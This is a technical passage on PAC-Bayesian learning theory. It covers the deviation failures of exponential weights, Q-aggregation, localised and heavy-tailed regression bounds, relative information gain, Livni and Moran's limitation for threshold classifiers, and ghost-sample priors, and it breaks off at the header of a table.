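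### Good on average, poor on many samples

All these bounds on exponential weights hold on average over samples. In *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation*, Dai, Rigollet and Zhang (2012) constructed a fixed-design example in which exponential weights does badly with a probability that does not shrink as N grows. Two predictors are enough to show this. The true function is zero. The first predictor equals √N·σ at one pattern and zero elsewhere, and the second equals (1 + √N)σ at another pattern and zero elsewhere. For N = 1,000 and σ² = 1, their errors against the true function are 1 and 1.064.

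Because of the noise, the second predictor has the lower empirical risk on 24 per cent of samples. Its lead in total squared error is then usually large compared with the temperature T = 4, so it receives almost all the weight. On about 18 per cent of samples, the combined predictor's risk exceeds the best one's by at least 0.05. On about 6 per cent of samples, the two total squared errors are so close that both weights lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The large errors at the two patterns then partly average out, and the risk is 0.13 to 0.48 below that of the better predictor. These gains are rarer than the losses but large enough to outweigh them, so the average excess risk is about −0.013, and a bound on this average cannot show the losses on individual samples.

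Dai and colleagues prove that for T = 4σ² the excess is at least σ²/(4√N) with probability at least 0.07. A similar result holds at every temperature for a list of at least 8√N suitably chosen predictors. In *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule*, Audibert found that the progressive mixture, despite its extra averaging, also has an excess of order 1/√N with positive probability.

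### Q-aggregation

The remedy is to reward disagreement when choosing the weights. Q-aggregation picks the distribution ρ that minimises

½ρ(r) + ½r(f_ρ) + K(ρ, π)/λ.

Exponential weights minimise the same expression with ρ(r) in place of the first two terms. The second of these is the empirical risk of the averaged predictor, which equals ρ(r) minus V, the variance of the predictions on the sample. The new objective is therefore ρ(r) − V/2 + K(ρ, π)/λ, which favours weights that keep disagreeing predictors in the mixture.

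In the example with two predictors, if one predictor's total squared error is D lower than the other's, its weight rises only to about 1/2 + D/2,064. Noise typically produces gaps below 350, so both weights stay between 0.3 and 0.7 on more than 99 per cent of samples. The combination's error against the true function is then below 0.6, compared with 1 for the best single predictor.

The general proof uses the curvature of the squared loss. Comparing the minimiser with any fixed γ leaves a negative term proportional to the mean squared distance between the predictors in the mixture and f_γ. The noise in the comparison also grows with that distance, but for λ ≤ N/(12σ²) the negative term is large enough to keep the exponential moment at most 1. The relative bounds for classification needed the margin condition to control disagreement, whereas here the curvature of the loss controls it for any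 list and any true function.

For fixed designs, Dai and colleagues obtained a global guarantee in which log M becomes log M + log(1/ε). With λ = N/(4σ²) and a uniform prior, the excess risk is at most (4σ²/N)[log M + log(1/ε)] with probability at least 1 − ε. *Optimal learning with Q-aggregation* (2013) treats the harder case of random patterns. Mourtada and colleagues localised both results by the same exchange of priors as before, with π_exp(−λR/3) as the localised prior. For fixed designs and λ = N/(12σ²), with probability at least 1 − ε,

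R(f_ρ) ≤ C_loc(N/(36σ²)) + 18σ² log(1/ε)/N.

Localisation improves the order of the bound but not its value for lists of ordinary length. At 99 per cent confidence, the last term of the localised bound alone is 83σ²/N, while the whole global bound for M = 1,000 is 46σ²/N. Even if the local complexity were zero, the localised bound would be smaller only for lists of more than ten million predictors. The constants in the proof were not optimised, so the true threshold for the method may be much lower.

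For random patterns and values between −b and b, the localised bound on the excess risk is

(c₁b²/N) · [ log Σ exp(−c₂NΔ_j/b²) + log(1/ε) ],

where c₁ and c₂ are universal constants without stated values. It settles a question of Lecué and Mendelson, who had asked for a bound that depends on how many predictors are close to the best instead of on the length of the list. They had proved one themselves, but only under a Bernstein condition, and it counted the predictors whose risk lies within order log M/N of the lowest.

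### When the local term cannot be smaller

Tsybakov showed that, for every estimator, some list of M predictors and some distribution give an average excess risk of at least a constant times b² log M/N. The sample cannot separate the predictors in these hard lists, so almost all of them count as nearly optimal. Adding M − K known bad predictors to a hard list of K gives the estimator no information, so the worst-case excess risk is still of order log K/N. The sum in the localised bound has the same order for such a list, so only the constants can be improved.

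On an unfavourable list, the local bound is looser than the global one. With N = 1,000, σ² = 1 and 999 predictors that each have an excess risk of 0.087, the fixed-design theorem for exponential weights gives a local bound of 0.071 on the average excess and a global bound of 0.028.

In the lower bound, the worst list can change with N. If the list and the distribution stay fixed while N grows, much faster rates are possible, as the last row of the table suggests. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) examines which methods achieve both kinds of guarantee. Picking the predictor with the lowest empirical risk does very well when the list and distribution are fixed. If values lie between 0 and 1 and Δ is the smallest positive excess risk on the list, the probability of a wrong choice is at most M exp(−NΔ²/8). For M = 1,000 and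 Δ = 0.05, this falls below 1 per cent at about 37,000 examples. When the list and distribution can change with N, however, this rule has the same slow worst-case rate as every other selection rule, √(log M/N).

Other methods have the opposite weakness. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) describes the star estimator, which takes the predictor with the lowest empirical risk and searches the line segments that join it to each of the others. It achieves the rate log M/N with high probability, but on one fixed pair of predictors its average excess risk is exactly 1/(8N) for every N. Q-aggregation with a uniform prior and without the divergence term achieves the optimal worst-case rate with high probability, and on each fixed problem its excess risk is at most zero except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in N. With the divergence term, every predictor gets positive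 weight, so the excess risk on some problems is never exactly zero, although it still shrinks exponentially.

For infinite lists, the best worst-case rate can be incompatible with an exponentially small probability of any excess risk. Høgsgaard and colleagues constructed a countably infinite list and a set of distributions for which one method achieves the first and another achieves the second, but no method achieves both.

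## Linear regression and losses without a bound

The aggregation bounds assumed either values in a fixed interval or Gaussian noise. Many losses have no upper limit, and labels can have much heavier tails than a Gaussian. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) gives standard examples of unbounded losses, including the squared, absolute and Huber losses for regression and the cross-entropy loss for classification. The duality lemma applies to any loss, but its bound on ρ(R) − ρ(r) is useful only if exp(λ(R − r)) has a moderate mean. Work on regression therefore usually assumes light-tailed losses, as *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

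For one predictor with a non-negative loss, the mean of exp(λ(R − r)) is always finite, because r cannot be negative. Localisation also requires the mean of exp(β(r − R)) to be finite, but this mean is infinite for every β > 0 if the probability that the loss exceeds t falls only as a power of t.

### Cutting off large differences

In the 2008 paper, Alquier extended Catoni's theorems to general losses, including those of regression and density estimation. An example with two predictors shows that a bound on the full risk needs some assumption about the tails of the loss. Let θ′ never incur a loss, and let θ incur a loss of cN with probability 1/N on each example and none otherwise. The risk of θ is c, which can be arbitrarily large. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, about 0.37, both predictors have zero loss on the whole sample, so no finite bound on the risk of θ computed from the sample alone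 can hold with 99 per cent confidence for every c.

Alquier therefore bounds a truncated difference. Let D_i be the loss of θ minus the loss of θ′ on example i, cut off at N/λ. The factor 1 − λD_i/N is never negative, and dividing it by its mean gives a variable with mean 1. The examples are independent, so

E[ Π (1 − λD_i/N)/(1 − λE[D_i]/N) ] = 1.

This identity replaces the exponential moment inequality and does not require light tails. The usual steps then give a bound on the difference of the truncated risks. Bounding the full difference requires a further assumption that limits what the truncation removed.

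If all losses lie between 0 and C and λ ≤ N/(2C), the truncation removes nothing. For predictors drawn from two posteriors, the difference in risk is then at most the difference in empirical risk, plus λ/N times the mean squared difference of their losses on the sample, plus the log-densities and log(1/ε) divided by λ. (The paper prints λ/(2N), which is slightly too small, because −log(1 − x) exceeds x + x²/2 for positive x.)

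With a fixed prior, the squared loss and a bounded model with d parameters, the estimators that minimise such a bound reach only the rate (d log N)/N. Alquier recovers d/N with Catoni's localised prior, using the bound

K(ρ, π_exp(−βR)) ≤ [K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) + a variance term]/(1 − β/γ) + β log(1/ε)/(γ − β),

where γ > β is a second inverse temperature. Alquier also allows for users who do not want to draw from a whole Gibbs posterior. They can keep only the fraction q of its weight with the lowest empirical risk, which adds log(1/q) to the dimension in the guarantee, or 4.6 for q = 0.01.

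### What was known about least squares

Audibert and Catoni (2010), in *Linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation*, looked for a guarantee of order d/N without strong assumptions. A predictor is a combination f = Σ θ_jφ_j of d given functions, with coefficients from a closed convex set. The best combination f* need not be the regression function, which is the mean label for each pattern. The aim is an estimator f̂ with

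R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ κ[d + log(1/ε)]/N

with probability at least 1 − ε, for some constant κ. Apart from special settings, no estimator can improve on the order d/N in the worst case.

The projection estimator achieves this order on average if the user knows the distribution of the patterns. It uses functions φ_j that are orthonormal under this distribution and estimates each coefficient by the sample mean of Yφ_j(X). The excess risk is the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients, so its mean is at most Σ E[Y²φ_j(X)²]/N. If the labels have conditional variance at most σ² and the regression function lies between −H and H, this bound is at most (σ² + H²)d/N.

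Ordinary least squares does not require this knowledge. However, the standard bound for its truncated version has a term of order (d log N)/N and multiplies the approximation error of the linear model by 8. If the model is wrong, that bound does not imply that the risk approaches R(f*).

Guarantees for penalised methods also depend on conditions. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the empirical risk. Audibert and Catoni illustrate an existing bound for it by dividing the patterns into d cells and letting φ_j be 1 on cell j and 0 elsewhere. When the noise and the coefficients are of order 1, the bound then has a term of at least d⁴/N², even without its logarithms. This term equals d/N at d = 10 and N = 1,000, and exceeds it for larger d. The bound also requires the penalty to be at most the probability of the rarest cell, so at 99 per cent confidence it needs at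 least about 2,100 examples. The Lasso, which penalises absolute coefficients, achieves (d₀ log d)/N when only d₀ of the functions matter, but the usual proofs need nearly orthogonal functions.

Two other results come closer to the aim. One follows from Alquier's localised bounds for bounded labels and has d log(3/q) in place of d, where q is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix whose entries are the means of φ_jφ_k. In the example with cells, q is the probability of the rarest cell. The logarithm is 3.4 with ten equally likely cells and 10.3 if the rarest cell has probability 0.0001. The other result, based on work by Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart, has at worst d log(N/d) but requires the labels to have exponential moments.

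### A localised theorem for general losses

The main theorem uses a quantity L_i(f, f′) that measures how much worse f does than f′ on example i. The posterior is the Gibbs distribution π_exp(−h), where h(f) is the logarithm of the average of exp(Σ L_i(f, f′)) over f′ drawn from a second prior, which may differ from π.

Two exponential moment inequalities give the bound. One compares the posterior with the localised prior π_exp(−βR), and the other controls the posterior's random normalising constant. Each may fail with probability ε/2, so the confidence term is 2 log(2/ε). The complexity enters through the function

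I(β) = −log π[exp(−β(R − R(f*)))] = ∫₀^β [π_exp(−ξR)(R) − R(f*)] dξ,

which is the integral over temperature, applied to the excess risk.

When exponential moments exist, the second prior can put all its weight on f*, and L_i can be t times the difference in loss, with t > 0. The unknown loss of f* then cancels when the posterior is normalised, which leaves the ordinary Gibbs posterior π_exp(−tNr). Audibert and Catoni assume that some a < 1 satisfies, for every f,

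log E[exp(t(loss of f − loss of f*))] ≤ t(1 + a)[R(f) − R(f*)],

log E[exp(−t(loss of f − loss of f*))] ≤ −t(1 − a)[R(f) − R(f*)].

A predictor f̂ drawn from the Gibbs posterior then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − ε,

[tN(1 − a) − β][R(f̂) − R(f*)] ≤ I(tN(1 + a)) − I(β) + 2 log(2/ε).

The term −I(β) is the effect of localisation. At β = 0 it vanishes, and for a uniform prior with f* inside the coefficient set, I(tN(1 + a)) grows like (d/2) log N. With β = btN for a fixed b, both inverse temperatures grow in proportion to N, and the difference I(tN(1 + a)) − I(β) is at most d log((1 + a)/b). The resulting guarantee for the squared loss is

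R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ [d log((1 + a)/b) + 2 log(2/ε)] / [tN(1 − a − b)].

The limit on the difference comes from a change of scale. Shrinking all distances from f* by a factor z reduces the volume by a factor of z^d. If f* has the lowest risk among all linear combinations, the excess risk is quadratic, so z = √((1 + a)/b) offsets the change in inverse temperature and the difference is at most (d/2) log((1 + a)/b). If f* lies on the boundary of the coefficient set, the excess risk can grow linearly, which requires z = (1 + a)/b and raises the limit to d log((1 + a)/b).

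If the patterns are fixed, the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and the model contains the regression function, direct calculation gives a = 2tσ². For random patterns, Audibert and Catoni prove the condition for light-tailed noise and predictors that differ by at most H. Their formula for a contains the exponential of an exponential, so the allowed values of t can be very small.

### Truncation for heavy tails

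Without exponential moments, the idea is to replace each large value by something close to its logarithm. Audibert and Catoni explain it for d = 1 and φ₁ = 1, where regression reduces to estimating the mean of Y. Suppose only that E[Y²] ≤ 1. Chebyshev's inequality limits the squared error of the sample mean to 1/(Nε) with probability 1 − ε, which is 0.1 at N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. They use instead

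m = (1/(tN)) Σ log(1 + tY_i + t²Y_i²/2), with t = √(2 log(2/ε)/N).

The exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves a polynomial, whose mean involves only the first two moments:

E[exp(tNm)] = (1 + tE[Y] + t²E[Y²]/2)^N ≤ exp(tNE[Y] + t²N/2).

Markov's inequality bounds the error from above, and a similar argument with −Y bounds it from below. The squared error is at most 2 log(2/ε)/N, or 0.011. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound for the truncated estimate is still 0.029, while Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 1,000 for the sample mean.

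For regression, the method truncates differences of losses, replacing W_i = t[(Y_i − f(X_i))² − (Y_i − f′(X_i))²] with T(W_i) = −log(1 − W_i + W_i²/2). The two are almost equal for small W; for example, T(0.1) is 0.0998. The function T reaches its maximum, log 2, at W = 1 and then falls slowly, so no single example can dominate the sum. Its exponential is at most 1 + W + W²/2, so the theorem needs only second moments. After truncation the loss of f* no longer cancels, so the posterior compares f with every f′ under the prior rather than with f*.

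The result requires two assumptions. Any two predictors in the model differ by at most H on every pattern, and the mean of (Y − f*(X))² given the pattern is at most σ² for every pattern. Together these imply that the mean squared difference between the losses of f and f* is at most (2σ + H)² times the excess risk of f, which is Bernstein's condition for an unbounded loss. With t = 0.32/(2σ + H)² and a uniform prior, a predictor drawn from the posterior satisfies, with probability at least 1 − ε,

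R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ (2σ + H)² [16.6d + 12.5 log(2/ε)]/N.

If f* is the best of all linear combinations, the constant 16.6 in the bound can be replaced by 8.3. The bound contains no logarithm of N and no eigenvalue, and it depends logarithmically on ε even if the labels have infinite third moments.

The constants are still large. For d = 10, N = 1,000, σ = H = 1 and ε = 0.01, the version with the constant 8.3 gives an excess risk bound of 1.34, although no predictor in this model can have an excess risk above 1. The bound falls to 0.1 at about 13,400 examples. The user must also know limits on H and σ. Audibert and Catoni consider the posterior practically impossible to compute, even for small d. They believe that the ordinary Gibbs posterior is not robust to heavy-tailed noise, but do not prove it.

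The limit on the variance of Y must hold for every pattern, because Audibert and Catoni show that a limit on the overall variance is not enough, even for two functions and a correct model. They give a small region of patterns a probability of 1/(2√N). Outside it Y is zero, and inside it Y takes one of two large values of opposite sign, one slightly more likely than the other. With 1,000 examples, about 16 fall in the region, where Y is ±7.95 with probabilities 0.563 and 0.437. That is too few examples to tell reliably which sign is more likely. For every estimator, some distribution of this kind gives an average excess risk of at least 1/(4√N), which is 0.0079 here, compared with d/N = 0.002.

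A companion paper, *Robust linear least squares regression* (Audibert and Catoni, 2011), studies estimators that users can compute. It shows that ordinary least squares also reaches the order d/N without exponential moments. When the sample is large enough, the estimator's excess risk is at most σ²[30d + 1,000 log(3/ε)]/N, where σ² is again the largest conditional mean of (Y − f*(X))². The theorem gives no explicit value for the required sample size.

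Another theorem in the paper does, but its condition depends on B, the largest ratio of a combination's squared maximum to its mean square. B is at least d because, for orthonormal functions, it equals the largest value of Σ φ_j², which has mean d. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the theorem therefore needs more than 39 million examples.

The paper's new estimator avoids the posterior and the average over f′. It chooses the coefficients with the lowest truncated loss relative to the strongest competitor. The guarantee is of order d/N at every confidence level and assumes finite fourth moments. Its constants are not explicit, but the paper reports experiments that favour the estimator.

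### Relative information gain

Gaussian process regression replaces the d functions with a possibly infinite family. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two patterns, and the prior is a random function whose values at any patterns are jointly Gaussian with covariance αk, where α > 0 is a scale. *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression* (Flynn, 2025) assumes fixed patterns, a true function f* in the space of functions that the kernel generates, and noise with exponential moments no larger than those of a Gaussian with variance σ². The excess risk of a function is its mean squared distance from f* at the N patterns.

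Let κ_1, …, κ_N be the eigenvalues of the matrix of kernel values between the patterns. Two standard measures of complexity are

information gain: γ(x) = ½ Σ log(1 + xκ_i),

effective dimension: d(x) = Σ xκ_i/(1 + xκ_i).

The information gain is the mutual information between the labels and a function drawn from the prior with α = 1, if the noise is Gaussian with variance 1/x. The effective dimension counts the directions in which the prior variance is large compared with the noise. Flynn observes that d(x) = 2xγ′(x) and defines the relative information gain as the difference

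γ(x, y) = γ(x) − γ(y), for x > y.

This is the extra information that the labels would give if the noise variance fell from 1/y to 1/x. Multiplying it by 2x/(x − y) gives a quantity that equals 2γ(x) at y = 0, approaches d(x) as y approaches x, and lies between d(x) and (x/y)d(x) for y > 0. If y is proportional to x, this quantity grows at the same rate as the effective dimension, whereas the ordinary information gain can be larger by a factor of order log N.

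The difference γ(x) − γ(y) arises from localisation. With a fixed prior, the divergence of the Gibbs posterior π_exp(−tNr) from the prior contains γ(2tα). Flynn's localised prior reweights the original one by

exp{−(s + 2σ²s²) Σ (f(x_i) − f*(x_i))²}, with 0 < s < t.

The extra 2σ²s² serves the same purpose as the enlarged risk R⁺ in Catoni's proof for classification. The unknown f* then drops out, and the divergence is from the Gibbs posterior at s, which contains γ(2tα, 2sα) instead. With probability at least 1 − ε, the average excess risk of the Gibbs posterior is at most

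[2γ(2tα, 2sα) + ‖f*‖²/(2α) + 2 log(1/ε)] / [N(t − 2σ²t² − s − 2σ²s²)],

where ‖f*‖ is the norm that the kernel defines and the denominator must be positive. The posterior mean is the kernel ridge regression estimate. Since the squared loss is convex, the bound covers that estimate too.

### Ten functions and a thousand examples

Flynn's bounds, before their final simplification, are easy to evaluate for a linear model with d = 10. Let the noise variance be 1, let the functions be orthonormal on the sample, give each coefficient a standard Gaussian prior, and let the squared coefficients of f* sum to 1. Ten eigenvalues then equal N and the rest are zero. At N = 1,000 and x = 1, the information gain is 34.5, the effective dimension is 9.99, and the relative information gain for y = 1/2 is 3.5, or 13.8 after scaling.

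With t = 1/4, s = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the fixed prior gives

[5 log(1 + N/2) + 0.5 + log 100] / (0.125N).

The localised prior gives, apart from a term below 0.1 in the numerator,

[5 log((1 + N/2)/(1 + N/25)) + 2 log 100] / (0.1042N).

| N | d/N | (d log N)/N | Fixed prior | Localised prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.461 | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0691 | 0.290 | 0.209 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00921 | 0.0382 | 0.0209 |
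| 1,000,000 | 0.0000100 | 0.000138 | 0.000566 | 0.000210 |

At N = 1,000 the two rates differ by a factor of 6.9, whereas the bounds differ by a factor of only 1.4. Localisation lowers the complexity term from 31.1 to 12.5, but the confidence term doubles to 9.2 and the denominator shrinks. Neither bound is close to the actual risk. Ordinary least squares has an average excess risk of 0.010, and a random draw from the Gibbs posterior has about 0.030.

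### Kernels with infinitely many functions

For an infinite family, Flynn keeps the D leading eigenfunctions of the kernel and uses the eigenvalues of the rest to bound their contribution. The leading part contributes at most ½D log(x/y) to the relative information gain, compared with ½D log(1 + k₀Nx/D) for the ordinary information gain, where k₀ is the largest value of k(x, x). The best D balances the leading part against the remainder, and the rate depends on how fast the eigenvalues decay.

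If the i-th eigenvalue is at most a constant times i^(−p) with p > 1, the excess risk is of order N^(−p/(p+1)), for example N^(−2/3) at p = 2. If the eigenvalues fall like exp(−ci^q) with 0 < q ≤ 1, the order is (log N)^(1/q)/N, while the ordinary information gain would give (log N)^(1+1/q)/N. The factor (log N)^(1/q) remains because the number of eigenfunctions that matter grows with N.

Both rates are the best possible in the worst case, and earlier work had already proved them for kernel ridge regression by other methods. Flynn derives them from a PAC-Bayesian bound, without the extra logarithms that a fixed prior had left. The polynomial rate requires setting α = N^(−1/(p+1)), so the user needs to know p.

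## Threshold classifiers and the limits of any prior

Localised priors improve on fixed ones because they depend on the unknown distribution of the data. This dependence is not always enough, even for a class of predictors as simple as the thresholds on a line. A threshold classifier with cut-off t labels a point x negative if x ≤ t and positive if x > t.

### An easy class to learn

A threshold can give a single point either label, but for two points x < x′, no threshold labels x positive and x′ negative. The class therefore has VC dimension 1 and can label N distinct points in only N + 1 of the 2^N possible ways. For this class (h = 1), Vapnik's inequality has a margin of 0.115 at N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01.

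The guarantee is much better if some threshold labels every example correctly (the realisable case). If a rule selects a threshold that makes no errors on the sample, its risk exceeds u only if no example fell in an interval of probability at least u directly to the left or right of the true threshold. This has probability at most 2(1 − u)^N, so the risk is at most log(2/ε)/N with probability at least 1 − ε. At N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 this bound is 0.0053, however many thresholds there are.

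### Livni and Moran's theorem

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that no PAC-Bayesian bound can reproduce this guarantee. They consider thresholds on the whole numbers and an arbitrary algorithm that turns N examples into a posterior ρ. For every such algorithm and every number T, however large, there is a realisable distribution such that, for any prior π, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

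K(ρ, π) > T or ρ(R) > 1/4.

An algorithm that reliably learns thresholds rarely has a risk above 1/4, so its divergence must be huge on a substantial share of samples.

Suppose the posterior spreads its weight evenly over all cut-offs between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. If the points are evenly spaced, a uniform prior works well, with a divergence of about log N. If the points are powers of two, however, at least half of the posterior weight lies between the smallest positive example and the next lower power of two, so the posterior shifts with the position of that one example. If that example is equally likely to be any of G powers of two, the average divergence from any prior is at least about log G − 1.4, and G can be arbitrarily large.

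The proof finds a similar arrangement of points for every algorithm.

1. **Find points on which the algorithm behaves regularly.** For each sample, consider the probability that a predictor drawn from the posterior labels a further point x positive. Ramsey's theorem, a result in combinatorics, guarantees that any sufficiently large ordered set contains a large subset with a regular pattern. Here it yields a large set of points on which this probability depends, almost exactly, only on the order and labels of the examples and on how many of them lie at or below x.
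2. **Choose the distribution.** Draw points uniformly from this set and label them by a threshold in the middle.
3. **Find a jump.** An algorithm that learns must label most low points negative and most high points positive. The probability of a positive label can change only at the N examples, so it must jump at one of them by at least a constant divided by N.
4. **Move that example.** Hold the other examples fixed. The example at the jump is then equally likely to be anywhere in a gap I between its neighbours, and the jump moves with it.
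5. **Compare with the prior.** Draw s predictors from the posterior, take a vote at each point, and search for the jump by repeatedly halving the gap. With s of order log log|I|/(jump)², this finds the example with probability at least one half. Predictors drawn from the prior carry no information about where the example fell, so the same search succeeds for a typical position with a probability of order 1/|I|. The divergence over s draws is s times K(ρ, π), which must therefore be of order log|I|.

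K(ρ, π) is therefore at least of order (jump)² · log|I|/log log|I|, which grows without limit as the set of points grows.

### Does the theorem cover localised priors?

It does, because the theorem introduces the algorithm first, then a distribution that may depend on the algorithm, and then "any prior". The prior may therefore depend on the distribution, as Catoni's π_exp(−βR) does. Livni and Moran state this explicitly, and *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, by Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, interprets the theorem the same way.

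The order also explains why no single distribution is hard for every algorithm. If the distribution of the points is known, one can place 100 cut-offs at its percentiles and give each a prior weight of 1/100. A rule that selects among them has a divergence of at most ln 100, about 4.6. But this rule depends on the distribution, and a real algorithm has only the sample. Localisation does not change this, because it adapts only the prior to the distribution.

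One might hope that Catoni's computable bound escapes, since it replaces the unknown prior with π_exp(−βr), which depends on the sample. The expansion behind that bound rules this out. With R⁺ and V as in the single-model proof,

K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) = K(ρ, π̄) − β[ρ(R⁺) − ρ(r)] − log V.

The enlarged risk R⁺ is at most 1, the bound requires β < N log 2, and V is at most 100 with probability 0.99. When V is at most 100, the computable divergence is at least K(ρ, π̄) − 0.69N − 4.6, so the guarantee is above 1 for a distribution on which K(ρ, π̄) exceeds 10N. Allowing for samples on which V is large or the bound fails, Catoni's guarantee exceeds 1/4 on at least 4 per cent of samples, even though the class is easy to learn.

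Weights over sub-models do not help either. A two-level prior on pairs (m, θ) induces a prior on predictors, and the divergence between two distributions on pairs is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions they induce on predictors. Mutual information bounds also fail, because the average posterior is another prior that depends on the data distribution.

### How much the limitation matters

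The theorem applies to practical methods. On a line, the nearest-neighbour rule gives each new point the label of the closest example. When the data are realisable, it acts as a threshold that makes no errors on the sample, so it learns quickly. Livni and Moran conclude that no algorithm with a useful PAC-Bayesian guarantee can match it on all such distributions. According to the NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of their paper, reviewers objected that the bound was loose and the problem was of little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that a tighter bound by Seeger can also fail, and that their result holds for any class that contains the one-dimensional thresholds, such as linear rules on many measurements.

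The number of possible points must be astronomically large, however. For n points, the regular set in the first step has a guaranteed size of

log(log(…log(n)…))/(40N)^(3N), with N logarithms,

when the error level is 1/4. Even for N = 2, the double logarithm of n must exceed 2.6 × 10¹¹ before this size reaches 1. Computers usually store numbers in 64 bits, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values. A uniform prior over that many cut-offs has a divergence of 44.4 from any single one, and with no errors on 1,000 examples, Catoni's fixed-prior bound is 0.048. This is nine times the direct guarantee of 0.0053, but it is still useful.

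Livni and Moran call this weak dependence on n perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. They show that the sample size needed for a useful bound grows at least in proportion to log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or below. In base 2, log* n is 5 for 64-bit numbers. They leave open whether a PAC-Bayesian bound can come close to this rate. They suggest borrowing from differentially private algorithms, whose output barely changes when one example changes, because such algorithms can learn thresholds with roughly (log* n)² examples.

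### A prior that depends on the points

The theorem requires a prior that does not depend on the sample. To get around this, one can train the prior on part of the data, or let it depend on all the points but not on which of them form the sample.

Take five training points, 12, 30, 41, 77 and 90, and five further points from the same distribution, 5, 26, 38, 60 and 83. The second set is a ghost sample, which Catoni calls a shadow sample. In order, the ten points are

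5, 12, 26, 30, 38, 41, 60, 77, 83, 90.

Every cut-off from 41 up to just below 60 gives these points the same labels. The ten points divide all cut-offs into 11 such groups, one below the first point, one above the last and nine in between, so cut-offs can produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings. A posterior on any one group has a divergence of at most log 11 ≈ 2.4 from a prior that gives each group a weight of 1/11. This bound is the same whether the line has a hundred possible cut-offs or infinitely many.

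Such a prior is legitimate because it does not depend on which points belong to the training sample. Catoni arranges the N training examples and kN ghost examples in N rows of k + 1. A partially exchangeable prior is one that stays the same when the entries of any row rotate. Since all examples come from the same distribution, each rotation is equally likely. For a fixed predictor, let r₁ be its error rate on the training sample, r₂ its error rate on the ghost sample and r̄ its error rate on all (k + 1)N examples. Averaging over the rotations leaves r̄ unchanged and gives

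average of exp{λ[Φ_{λ/N}(r̄) − r₁]} ≤ 1.

This is the exponential moment inequality from the fixed-prior proof, with r̄ in place of the true risk R. The prior does not change under the rotations either, so the rest of the proof is the same. The earlier bounds, including the localised and relative ones, therefore hold with r̄ in place of R.

Solving for r₂ gives a guarantee for single predictors. If Δ(θ) is the group of predictors that label all (k + 1)N points as θ does, then with probability at least 1 − ε, for every θ and every λ > 0,

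r₂(θ) ≤ [(k + 1)/k] · [1 − exp{−(λr₁(θ) + log(1/π(Δ(θ))) + log(1/ε))/N}]/(1 − e^(−λ/N)) − r₁(θ)/k.

The user can choose λ freely, without a grid, because the best λ depends only on quantities that the rotations leave unchanged. For thresholds, each group can have prior weight 1/[(k + 1)N + 1]. With no errors on 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.024 for k = 1 and 0.015 for k = 15. Averaging over the ghost sample, which the user need not observe, then leads to bounds on the risk itself.

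For a class with VC dimension h, the term log(1/π(Δ(θ))) is at most h log(e(k + 1)N/h). With N = 1,000, h = 10 and an empirical risk of 0.20, Catoni's bound is 0.539 for k = 1 and 0.409 for k between 15 and 17, compared with 0.460 from Vapnik's inequality. A larger ghost sample helps because it brings r₂ closer to r̄, while the complexity term grows only logarithmically.

### Conditional mutual information

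Grünwald and colleagues use one ghost example for each training example. Their prior may depend on the N unordered pairs, including labels, but not on which member of each pair is the training example. The complexity is the average of K(ρ, π) over ghost samples. For a class of VC dimension d, they construct a prior and a rule that minimises sample errors, with a divergence of at most d log(2N). For thresholds, the rule selects the smallest of the best cut-offs. Knowing the labels excludes at least one of the 2N + 1 groups of cut-offs, so the divergence is at most log(2N), or 7.6 at N = 1,000.

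The best prior of this kind is the average posterior over all 2^N ways of choosing one example from each pair. The average divergence is then the conditional mutual information between the choice and the predictor, given the pairs. Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced this measure in 2020, and unlike ordinary mutual information, it is always finite. A deterministic rule has at most 2^N outputs for given pairs, so the measure never exceeds N log 2. That limit is too large for a useful guarantee, but for thresholds the small number of groups lowers it to log(2N).

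Catoni and Audibert had already used the expected divergence from exchangeable priors. Grünwald and colleagues added fast rates under Bernstein's condition. Suppose that a threshold determines each label but random noise flips it with probability 0.2. The condition then holds with C = 1/0.6, and for the rule above the risk exceeds the empirical risk on average by at most

48 log(2N)/N.

This is 0.37 at N = 1,000 and 0.0059 at N = 100,000. Vapnik's margins, which hold with 99 per cent confidence, are 0.115 and 0.013.

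The version of the bound for a single sample is much weaker. Its confidence term is 24 log(1/ε)/(0.083√N). At 99 per cent confidence, this falls to 0.1 only with about 176 million examples. Some term of order 1/√N is unavoidable because empirical risks fluctuate, but this term no longer multiplies the complexity.

### Catoni's thresholding example

An appendix to Catoni's monograph works out the bounds for rules that compare each of h measurements, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with its own threshold. The h comparisons have 2^h possible combinations of outcomes, and a response table a assigns a label to each combination. The fixed prior is uniform over the thresholds and over the possible labels for each table entry.

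Let L_t be the volume of the cell around t, meaning all threshold vectors that give the same answers as t on the training patterns. The posterior is uniform on this cell and keeps the table a. It behaves almost like a single rule, because for a fixed t a new pattern falls inside the cell's limits with probability at most 2h/(N + 1). With two labels, its divergence is

K(ρ, π) = log(1/L_t) + 2^h log 2.

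There are at most (N + 1)^h cells, so at least one has a divergence of at most h log(N + 1) + 2^h log 2. But the cell the user needs may be much smaller. The table shows the effect for one measurement and N = 1,000. The training values are spread evenly over an interval of the given width, the rule makes no errors on the sample, and ε = 0.01.

| Width of the interval | Length of a cell | K(ρ, π) | Fixed-prior bound |
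|---|---|---|---|
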